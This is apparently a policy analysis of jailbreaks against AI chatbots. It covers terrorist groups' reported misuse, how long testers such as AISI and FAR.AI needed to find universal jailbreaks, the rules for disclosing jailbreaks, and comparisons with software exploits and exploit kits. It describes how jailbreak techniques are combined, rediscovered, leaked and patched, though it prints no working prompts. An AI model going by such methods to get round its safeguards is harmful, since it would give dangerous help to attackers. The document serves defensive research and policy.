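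According to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a former ISWAP commander said that one could simply ask a chatbot how to build a bomb and it would explain. If he was right, that chatbot needed no jailbreak. But he may have left out jailbreak steps that he found boring, or never known about them because the AI unit handled them. Without the chat logs, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak was involved.

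Former members described practical gains from AI, such as stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But the factions were also gaining experience, searching the internet and getting other help from abroad, so any improvement could have several causes. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and doesn't claim that AI made possible any attack they couldn't otherwise have carried out.

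Juelich's interviewees said AI was crucial in teaching ISWAP to arm drones because it finally gave them specific answers. But ISWAP had already been experimenting for a long time and had received foreign assistance, so the interviewees may be giving AI too much credit. Some people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following AI instructions, although Juelich says it is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the men carried them out badly.

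Other specialists mostly expect modest effects. Bacon estimated that AI makes established groups perhaps 5% or 10% better at some of the things they do, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich largely agrees about the present but warns that small gains can add up until a group solves a problem that had blocked it. Both views are compatible with jailbreak methods spreading through in-person teaching, because they concern how much harm the knowledge does, not how it spreads.

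### The companies' replies

Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic on her findings before publication. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that its technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". It is unclear from the statement which responses they reviewed. If they saw only quotations from interviews, the evidence for their conclusion would be weak, since a man's memory of an answer is naturally vaguer than the answer itself. Gemini's logs would be much better evidence, but Google would have had to identify the accounts first.

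AI companies replied that their safeguards had become stronger since the study period and that some of the information also had legitimate uses. Both points are fair. Most of the methods former members described date from 2024 or earlier, and the best-defended models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak. Juelich accepts that some companies have improved, and her study doesn't test whether the same methods would work today.

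Recent tests suggest that the problem hasn't gone away, however. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests in which investigators used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Juelich. In July, The New York Times reported that Tech Against Terrorism had given thousands of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases to more than two dozen models. They refused fully only 57% of the time. For explosives the figure was about 80%, and for improvised chemical weapons about a third. (An answer that falls short of a full refusal may still be useless to a bomb-maker.)

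Averages like these understate what a group with accounts at several companies can get. Suppose each of the six chatbots refuses a certain request 80% of the time. If the refusals are independent, at least one chatbot will answer 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74). The true figure would be lower, because models tend to flag the same requests as dangerous. But the group needs only one useful answer, which its AI unit can then pass to everyone who asks.

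Juelich therefore wants minimum safety standards for all providers, and wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups whose members share methods and keep trying after a refusal. Such groups resemble ISWAP's AI unit more closely than a lone tester who gives up after a few attempts. She also points out that even the strongest safeguards achieve little if capable open-weight models are freely available. A foreign trainer could bring one on a laptop with its refusals already removed, leaving the developer no account to suspend.

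## Jailbreaks that take specialists to find

Most jailbreaks in real use so far have been simple, public or easy to teach, so a defence that relies on jailbreaks being hard to find works poorly against them. It works better for the best-defended hosted models, where even a specialist may need many hours to find a working technique. How much it protects those models depends on how many hostile people are also searching, how well the finder keeps the technique secret and how quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak.

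### Finding times at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards by trying to break them and records how much working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. On the later one, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

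This is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. They have to work at it, because more capable models are not automatically safer. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

However, both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against better than almost anything else. Davies, who works at AISI, says one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The newest models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours. The low-discoverability defence can therefore hold for a model on one subject but not on another.

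AISI has since tested two OpenAI models for help with cyberattacks.

| Model | Subject | Time AISI needed | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in the comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | A public jailbreak that still worked |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | A new universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
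| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks AISI had found by launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

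The table is not good evidence of a trend, because its subject changes halfway down and AISI's methods have improved along with the safeguards. The testers of GPT-5.6 also had help that a criminal wouldn't have. They could read the reasoning of the system that monitors the model, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An equally skilled outsider would probably have needed much longer.

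The newer GPT-6 Astra seems even harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long exchanges, and reports that it was tested against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It is unclear how long a specialist would need to find a new jailbreak.

The best evidence for the defence is still Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says testers found no universal jailbreak in it before launch. AISI, one of those testers, had jailbroken every system it had tried until then. Fable 5 is the only one of these models that might plausibly take months to jailbreak, which is the level of effort that earns a jailbreak the lowest discoverability score on Anthropic's draft scale.

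### What automated searches and old jailbreaks add

Developers also use automated searches to find jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill. With OpenAI's blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time at first, and never after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

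Very few criminals could afford a search on that scale. But AISI's experts often found jailbreaks in the same model within hours, so the cost of an automated search is a poor guide to how easily a skilled person can jailbreak a model.

Another measure is how many old jailbreaks still work on a new model. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks through a bug-bounty programme and tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new release. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

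The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it. The model came back in July with an extra classifier, so a complete count now could be higher or lower. The fall is still encouraging, because somebody who relies on an old list of jailbreaks has much less to work with. However, anyone with 0DIN's catalogue could have jailbroken Fable 5 on its first day without finding a new jailbreak.

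Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or how many of the 11 were universal. Most of 0DIN's jailbreaks are probably fairly narrow or concern milder subjects, since FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak.

### Hard-to-find jailbreaks are not weak

A jailbreak that takes great effort to find might be fairly harmless if it made the model less capable. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can reduce a model's capability, especially when the model has to work through a complicated disguise to understand the request. If jailbreaks always did this, developers could worry less about the ones that only specialists can find.

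In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using questions mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score when jailbroken, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest level of effort. The strongest jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2%.

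The researchers work at Anthropic, which would have benefited from the opposite result. They did find larger losses, averaging 40%, in a preliminary test on a longer task, so a jailbreak may be less useful for work with many steps. But the GPT-5.6 results suggest this isn't always true, since the model lost almost nothing on hacking tasks, which also take many steps. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a hard-to-find jailbreak does little.

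### FAR.AI's audit of four models

FAR.AI's audit is the main evidence that specialists are often unnecessary. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
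| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The team first tried each combination on eight forbidden requests in each of five fields. If a combination succeeded on at least half of a field's requests, the team tried it on 24 new ones. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied. An AI system graded the answers. People who checked 600 of its grades found that it had missed about a quarter of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks, so the totals are more likely too low than too high.

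The expert's success rate on Grok 4.5 was 77%, compared with 6.3% for random choice. At that rate, someone with good judgment about which techniques to combine would usually succeed on the first or second attempt. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, which suggests that experience saved time and money but wasn't essential.

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and Timm and colleagues offer them as a way to compare models. A beginner would pay more or spend a lot of time building the software. The researchers also didn't check the models' responses for accuracy, so some of these jailbreaks may have produced detailed but wrong answers.

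FAR.AI's zeros mean that simple combinations of public techniques no longer work on these models. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't rule out a determined specialist finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI used fixed prompts and left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies, which take more resources but work better on well-defended models. It also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, although AISI had found one in six hours.

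The audit also shows that an assessor who scores jailbreaks one at a time could accurately give each one a low discoverability score even though the model is easy to jailbreak. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways, so two people searching at random would almost never find the same combination. But an attacker needs only one that works, and if the random sample is roughly representative, several million of the combinations are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

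### A jailbreak found by accident and then found again

In September 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper was building a research tool to help detect misbehaviour in AI systems when he noticed that a prompt he had written for it might also work as a jailbreak. Within two or three hours he had it working reliably on one model, and in about three days he confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried. When he searched the literature afterwards, he found that other people had already published every technique in the prompt.

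Pliny the Liberator later posted a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 based on an idea similar to Barton-Cooper's. Barton-Cooper hadn't published his jailbreak, so Pliny presumably reached the idea independently. A developer who had understood and blocked the shared idea might have stopped both prompts.

Barton-Cooper has since tried his jailbreak on 23 models with 179 forbidden requests. The newer Claude models he tested answered none of them, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered all 179. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks when it didn't reason first. As in FAR.AI's audit, the same technique worked very well against some companies' models and not at all against others'.

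This is the clearest known case of independent rediscovery of a universal jailbreak, but one case can't show how common rediscovery is. Researchers have estimated rediscovery rates for software flaws, and bug-bounty programmes could do the same for jailbreaks, since they must sometimes receive the same technique from two people. If they published how often that happens and how much time separates the reports, assessors could base discoverability scores on data rather than intuition.

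### The chance that an attacker gets there before the fix

A simple model combines the effects of difficulty, secrecy and speed. Suppose a researcher has reported a jailbreak to the developer, who takes T months to fix it. Meanwhile, k hostile people are searching, each with a small monthly chance λ of finding the same jailbreak. It also leaks to a hostile user at a monthly rate of m.

The chance that one searcher still hasn't found it after T months is exp(−λT). If they all search independently, the chance that none of the k has found it is exp(−kλT). The chance that it hasn't leaked is exp(−mT). Multiplying these gives the chance that no attacker has the jailbreak, so the chance that at least one does is

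1 − exp(−(kλ + m)T).

For illustration, take 50 hostile searchers and a leak rate of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of a leak each month. (Nobody has measured either number.)

| Each searcher's monthly chance | Fix after one month | Fix after three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 1.5% |

Making the jailbreak ten times harder to find helps a lot, but fixing it ten times faster helps more, because a quick fix protects against both leaks and people searching for the jailbreak. Anthropic took a little under three weeks to train a classifier against the technique Amazon reported. If the model had stayed online, a fix at that speed would have left a chance of about 30% for the easier jailbreak and 9% for the harder one.

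Leaks become the main danger once a jailbreak is hard to find. If each of the 50 searchers has a 1% chance of finding it in a month, together they contribute 0.5 to the total monthly rate, compared with 0.1 from leaks. If each has only a 0.1% chance, their contribution falls to 0.05, while leaks still contribute 0.1. Even if nobody else could find this harder jailbreak, the chance of an attacker having it after a month would fall only from 14% to 9.5%, the same reduction as halving the leak rate.

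Even when a jailbreak took months to find, how long it stays secret therefore depends on how many people know about it and how likely each is to leak it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given month, 20 people would produce the leak rate in the example. A developer's own staff, outside testers and government officials could easily add up to 20.

### Where the searchers are not independent

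The formula assumes that the searchers work separately, but they often read the same papers and forums. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new paper gives each of the 50 searchers a 2% monthly chance of finding the jailbreak, and that without the paper none of them can find it. Each searcher's average chance is still 1%, but the chance that an attacker has the jailbreak after a month falls from 45% to 38%. If the paper appears, that chance is 67%. When searchers share ideas, the outcome depends more on what has just become public and less on any one searcher's luck.

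Researchers who report jailbreaks read the same papers and forums as other people looking for them, so a technique that one of them finds is more likely than most to be within others' reach at about the same time. Barton-Cooper and Pliny had access to the same published techniques, which may be why they arrived at similar jailbreaks. Assessors who treat a reported jailbreak as a random draw from all the undiscovered ones will probably underestimate the chance that someone else will find it.

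News of a jailbreak can also attract people to look for it and give them a rough idea of where to start, even if the technique stays secret. But when many people probe a model, they leave many suspicious requests in its logs, which may lead the developer to fix the weakness sooner. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The formula's most serious limitation is that it covers only one jailbreak. Suppose a model has ten other unreported jailbreaks, and each of the 50 searchers has a 0.1% chance per month of finding each one. The chance that somebody finds at least one within a month is 39%. Fixing the reported jailbreak doesn't lower that chance unless the fix also blocks related techniques. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6, where another universal jailbreak followed each round of fixes, suggests that a developer should assume there are more.

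### Whether reported jailbreaks stay confidential

Jailbreaks are easiest to keep secret before a model is released. Four private organisations started testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. If a technique had leaked during those weeks, an attacker would have had no public model to use it on.

After release, developers rely mostly on bug bounties with non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants cannot see the criteria the company uses to grade their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe complaints that signatories have no recourse if the company rejects a submission. They quote one potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty who was interested in the work but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask".

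Confidentiality agreements probably reduce leaks among the researchers who sign them. But a researcher who refuses to sign may still find the jailbreak, and is then not bound to keep it secret and often has no safe way to report it. Testing for harmful answers can break a developer's usage rules, and the legal protections that companies offer to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. No published figures show whether strict terms prevent more leaks than they cause.

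Reporting a jailbreak only helps if someone acts on the report. In the example above, even the harder jailbreak has a 59% chance of reaching an attacker if the developer leaves it unfixed for six months. xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply. Newer Grok models resist his jailbreak much better, so the company may have fixed it without telling him, but he can't confirm this. A finder who hears nothing from the developer can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

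A jailbreak that a developer has marked as resolved may still work. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's claim that Anthropic marked two of his jailbreaks as resolved, but one later worked on Claude again with exactly the same prompts. He also says the company didn't answer his messages about it. If he is right, the fix may never have worked, or a later change to the model or its safeguards may have undone it. Developers could catch the second problem by rerunning old jailbreaks on every new version, as OpenAI says it did for Astra.

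Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people instead to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but has nowhere to describe the technique that produced the answer. They also dispute Google's reason, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick classifier for Fable 5 supports them, though AISI's repeated successes suggest Google is right that the underlying problem takes long-term work to fix.

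Fear of lawsuits may also discourage replies. Legal scholars have warned that a company's written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but no direct evidence links it to any particular unanswered report.

### Reasons for secrecy, and ways to limit it

Developers have good reason to keep jailbreaks secret until they have fixed them, because attackers can immediately use any that researchers publish too early. OpenAI withholds parts of its safety analysis because the details could help attackers. Outside researchers accept much of this reasoning. FAR.AI, for example, published its results without the working prompts and gives the full version only to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it.

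Secrecy is harder to justify after a fix, but developers do have an argument for it. Many fixes block particular wordings, so a full description might help someone find a variation that still works. The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, reported that one jailbreak worked with exactly the same wording on the products of eight companies. If the first company to fix it had published the prompt, it would have exposed the users of the other seven.

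The best argument against agreements that stop a finder from telling other companies about a jailbreak is that those companies' models would stay vulnerable until somebody else found it. Anthropic's open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks avoids this problem but doesn't pay finders, even though Anthropic itself has written that they may be tempted to sell to criminals if no legitimate channel pays well.

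FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026, could make such reports easier to file. It sends them into CERT/CC's existing process, so whoever finds a flaw doesn't need a contact at each company. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond.

Telling more people about a jailbreak increases the leak rate, but it can also shorten the time to fix. If wider sharing doubles the leak rate and halves the time to fix, the risk from leaks in the formula stays the same, because twice the rate applies for half the time, and the risk from hostile searchers halves. Sharing a jailbreak with the other affected developers is therefore worthwhile whenever it speeds up the fix by at least the same factor as it increases the leak rate.

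Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements permanently keep secret only the full prompts and the harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or an agreed period had passed. An independent body would publish how severe reported jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them. This would reveal very little to attackers and would give outsiders their first reliable figures for T, the number in the formula that developers control most directly.

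## Software exploits and malware kits

Researchers have measured how often two people find the same software flaw, and how attacks on a flaw change once it becomes public. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. As with a jailbreak, thousands of unskilled people can use an exploit once one skilled person has found it. The figures partly support the low-discoverability defence, since most secret exploits reached few victims. They are less useful for predicting how long a fix to an AI model will hold, because companies repair software and AI models very differently.

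### From a secret exploit to a rented kit

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it, sell it or keep it for their own attacks. An attack on a flaw that nobody has made public, called a zero-day attack, is very hard to stop because no patch exists and antivirus programs don't recognise the exploit. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) puts the market price of a new flaw at $5,000 to $250,000. Buyers who pay that much usually attack sparingly, because each attack risks exposing the exploit.

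A secret flaw normally becomes public when the software's maker or a researcher describes it, ideally when a patch is available. Researchers may also post demonstration code so that others can check their own systems. Attackers can adapt this code, or work out the flaw by studying the patch. Eventually somebody may add the exploit to a kit, a program on a web server that tries a collection of exploits on each visitor's browser. The kit's author can sell copies or rent out a ready-to-use server.

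Blackhole was the most popular kit of 2012. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) studied 77,000 malicious web addresses that spring and found that Blackhole accounted for 29% of them. A victim typically opened a legitimate website that criminals had hacked. The page sent the browser through a chain of other addresses to a Blackhole server, which checked the browser and its plug-ins, chose a suitable exploit and installed the kit customer's malware.

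| Role | What the person supplies | Typical price |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | A new exploit | $5,000 to $250,000 |
| Kit author | A working server, with updates and support | $50 an hour to $500 a month |
| Traffic seller | Visitors to attack | $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits |
| Customer | The malware to install | Pays the others |

The customer didn't need to understand the exploits, much like a subscriber to a jailbroken chatbot. Attacks were also very cheap. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that 9% to 14% of visits led to an infection, so a thousand visits would infect roughly 90 to 140 computers. At the prices in the table, the traffic cost at most about three cents per infected computer. (The screenshots are anecdotal, so this is only a rough figure.)

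Blocking individual servers did little to stop the business. The domains that hosted exploits stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours, but their operators kept replacing them. Grier and colleagues found at least 32 families of malware spreading through infected web pages, including programs that stole passwords, sent spam and sold fake antivirus software.

Blackhole's author also bought exploits for a second kit, Cool, which was more expensive and available to only a few customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site. In 2012 a researcher called Kafeine pointed out that Cool contained an exploit from Duqu, malware thought to be related to the Stuxnet cyberweapon. About a week later the same exploit appeared in Blackhole. The same thing happened in November with a Java flaw. Kafeine guessed that one person or team was behind both kits. If so, the seller charged extra for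 an exploit while it was obscure and moved it to the mass-market kit once a researcher had publicised it.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Measuring how much disclosure matters requires a record of attacks that nobody recognised at the time. Bilge and Dumitras, who worked for the antivirus company Symantec, had such a record in their data on the programs that people had downloaded on 11 million Windows computers since February 2008, which included programs that no antivirus product yet considered malicious. They took files that Symantec later linked to known flaws and checked whether anyone had downloaded them before the flaws became public.

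"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

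This is the best evidence from software that secrecy limits the number of victims. The size of the increase is less certain, because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and a single file can set off many detections. They also missed many early attacks in which the file changed form each time. Both problems would exaggerate the increase, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000.

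The secret attacks were few but often serious, since most seem to have been aimed at chosen targets. Stuxnet's victims, for example, included a nuclear facility. The number of victims was also not always low. Malware using one of the flaws behind Stuxnet reached about 1.5 million of the computers before disclosure, and some of it could spread by itself, which a jailbreak can't do.

Attackers sometimes use an exploit more widely when they expect it to become public. In 2011, hackers broke into the security company RSA using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. Bilge and Dumitras report that in the two weeks before the flaw became public, somebody sent the exploit file to 15 organisations, apparently to get as much use out of it as possible. A developer who tells many people that a jailbreak fix is coming could cause a similar rush to use the jailbreak.

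Attackers also kept using the exploits for a long time. Of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws, 58% were still detecting attacks at the end of the study, in some cases more than three years after disclosure. The researchers think much of the growth came from people putting proven exploits into other malware. Tensor Trust players similarly copied the attacks that had just robbed them.

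Public databases had a release date for demonstration code for only four of the 18 flaws. Each date was within a day of the flaw's disclosure, so the effect of releasing the code can't be separated from the effect of disclosure. By then, attackers had been exploiting those four flaws for at least eight months. The first public appearance of an exploit is therefore very weak evidence of when attackers got it, and the same is probably true of a jailbreak prompt.

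More recent figures suggest that most public exploit code goes unused. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted over 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025. Some of this code was AI-generated and didn't work. VulnCheck also recorded 884 flaws as newly exploited that year, of which about 420 had 2025 catalogue numbers. Attackers were therefore known to have used at most about 4% of the 2025 flaws that had exploit code. Attackers also don't always need public code. About a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

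### EternalBlue from patch to worm

EternalBlue is the best-known case of a closely held exploit becoming public. It attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and security researchers widely attribute it to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017.

| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
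| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry ransomware begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya malware begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry and NotPetya both used the EternalBlue exploit to spread between computers without any action by the victims. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites the two attacks as examples of the danger of governments keeping software flaws for their own use, since criminals can exploit the same flaws wherever they remain unpatched.

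The exploit got out through a leak, so the difficulty of finding it gave no protection. Even if the agency's specialists had needed years to find it, the Shadow Brokers could still have published it in an afternoon. A jailbreak that a developer, several testing companies and a government all keep on file could leak in the same way, however hard it was to find.

Microsoft fixed the flaw a month before the leak and about two months before WannaCry. By the standard of most jailbreak cases, this was a success, because the fix came before the technique spread. The attacks still succeeded because many organisations hadn't installed the patch. If Windows had been a hosted service, the fix on 14 March would have protected everyone that day.

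The leak also offers a little evidence about how often others rediscover the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that, of five serious flaws in the leak, only one had already appeared in someone else's attacks and been patched. The paper warns against relying on this 20% rate because nobody outside the NSA knows how many other flaws the agency held.

### How often two people find the same flaw

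Two studies from 2017 tried to estimate properly how often software flaws are rediscovered, to inform the American debate about whether the government should keep such flaws secret. Their estimates were quite different.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Over 200 that a private group had built exploits for, 2002 to 2016 | 2,679 serious flaws that people reported to four software projects, 2009 to 2017 |
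| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party reports the flaw before the public learns of it |
| Main result | About 5.7% in a year | 12.7% overall |
| Short-term result | Under 1% in 90 days | 6.9% in a month for Chrome, 13.9% for Android |

Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of exploits for their RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before the flaw it used became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Over 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed 40% of the flaws.

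Herr and colleagues used records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Their first version gave a rate of 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Within days of its publication, Herr and Schneier's *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) reported two mistakes. Some of the Chrome "duplicates" were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automatic testing system. The researchers checked the data by hand and lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

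The figures of 5.7% and 12.7% understate the gap between the studies because they cover different periods. Herr and colleagues could usually see a second report only until a patch came out, which might be a few weeks. Chrome's rate in the first month was already higher than the RAND collection's rate in a year.

Most of the difference probably comes from which flaws the studies covered. People who report flaws in Chrome or Android often work on the same popular product at the same time, with the same tools and for the same rewards. The private group looked for flaws it could keep and use. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws and use different methods, since automatic testing often finds different flaws than people do by reading code. An easy flaw that a bounty hunter would soon report is also a poor choice for a long-lasting exploit.

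The RAND figure and the study by Herr and colleagues both leave out people who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about rival spies doing this. Herr and colleagues also miss second reports that nobody recorded. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

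For jailbreaks, the better comparison depends on who is looking for them. Many hobbyists and bounty hunters test each new chatbot within hours of its release, which resembles the search for flaws in Chrome. A jailbreak that takes a specialist months to find may be more like the flaws in the RAND collection. The harder jailbreak in the earlier probability example had roughly a 5% chance of rediscovery in a month, which falls between the two sets of results. But that example counted only hostile searchers, while these studies count anyone who reports or publishes a flaw.

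Ablon and Bogart have two other results that bear on the low-discoverability defence. They found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret, though their sample was small enough to miss a real effect. If the same is true of jailbreaks, an assessor can't learn much about the chance of rediscovery by examining the technique. They also found that exploits bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 years overall. One plausible reason is that someone outside the group already knew about them, although sellers may also have kept their best exploits for themselves.

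### Flaws and exploits in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws, but attackers still use very few of them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

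The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years and attackers may not exploit those from 2026 until years later. The count also excludes attacks that went unnoticed or unreported.

It is unclear whether attackers are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days was about 200, roughly the same as in the two previous years. A large increase in new flaws can shorten the median by itself, because attackers have more recent flaws to choose from. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the share exploited on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. The share then fell back to 23.4%.

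Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger of AI-assisted discovery has so far been exaggerated. However, his sample consists mostly of flaws that defenders found and reported, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to disclose it. The figures are decent evidence that defenders' AI discoveries haven't yet caused a wave of attacks, but they provide little information about what attackers are finding with AI.

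Few of the flaws that AI finds have become public. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those. Many of the others may still be unfixed, and somebody else could find them in the meantime.

AI will probably also make rediscovery more common. Herr and colleagues counted it as rediscovery when two people found the same flaw with the same testing tool, because criminals can use that tool too. If attackers and defenders now ask similar AI models to search the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, and rediscovery rates from 2017 may be too low. Automated searches for jailbreaks could also lead more people to find the same ones.

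### Where the comparison with jailbreaks holds

The largest difference between exploits and jailbreaks is in how a fix reaches people and how much it covers.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The maker, then each user | The developer | Each person with a copy |
| What the fix covers | That flaw, in patched copies | The technique and perhaps some variants | Only copies that users replace |
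| What attackers can do next | Attack unpatched computers | Reword the jailbreak | Keep using the old copy |

Developers of hosted models can fix a flaw for every user at once. Anthropic's new classifier applied to all of Fable 5's users as soon as the model returned, whereas WannaCry spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed a patch released two months earlier. Publishing the details of a jailbreak after a fix should therefore be safer than publishing an exploit for a flaw that millions of computers still have.

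The advantage is smaller if a reworded jailbreak still works, as happened with DAN, because a patch for a specific software flaw usually closes it for good. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. Programmers can close each opening they find, but after decades of effort they haven't eliminated this kind of attack. SQL injection seems a better comparison than a single flaw, though it still somewhat understates the developers' difficulty, because requests in ordinary language lack the strict grammar of database commands.

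Open-weight models are worse than most software on both counts. People who run an old version of Windows usually want the patch, even if they are slow to install it, while people who run models stripped of their safeguards don't.

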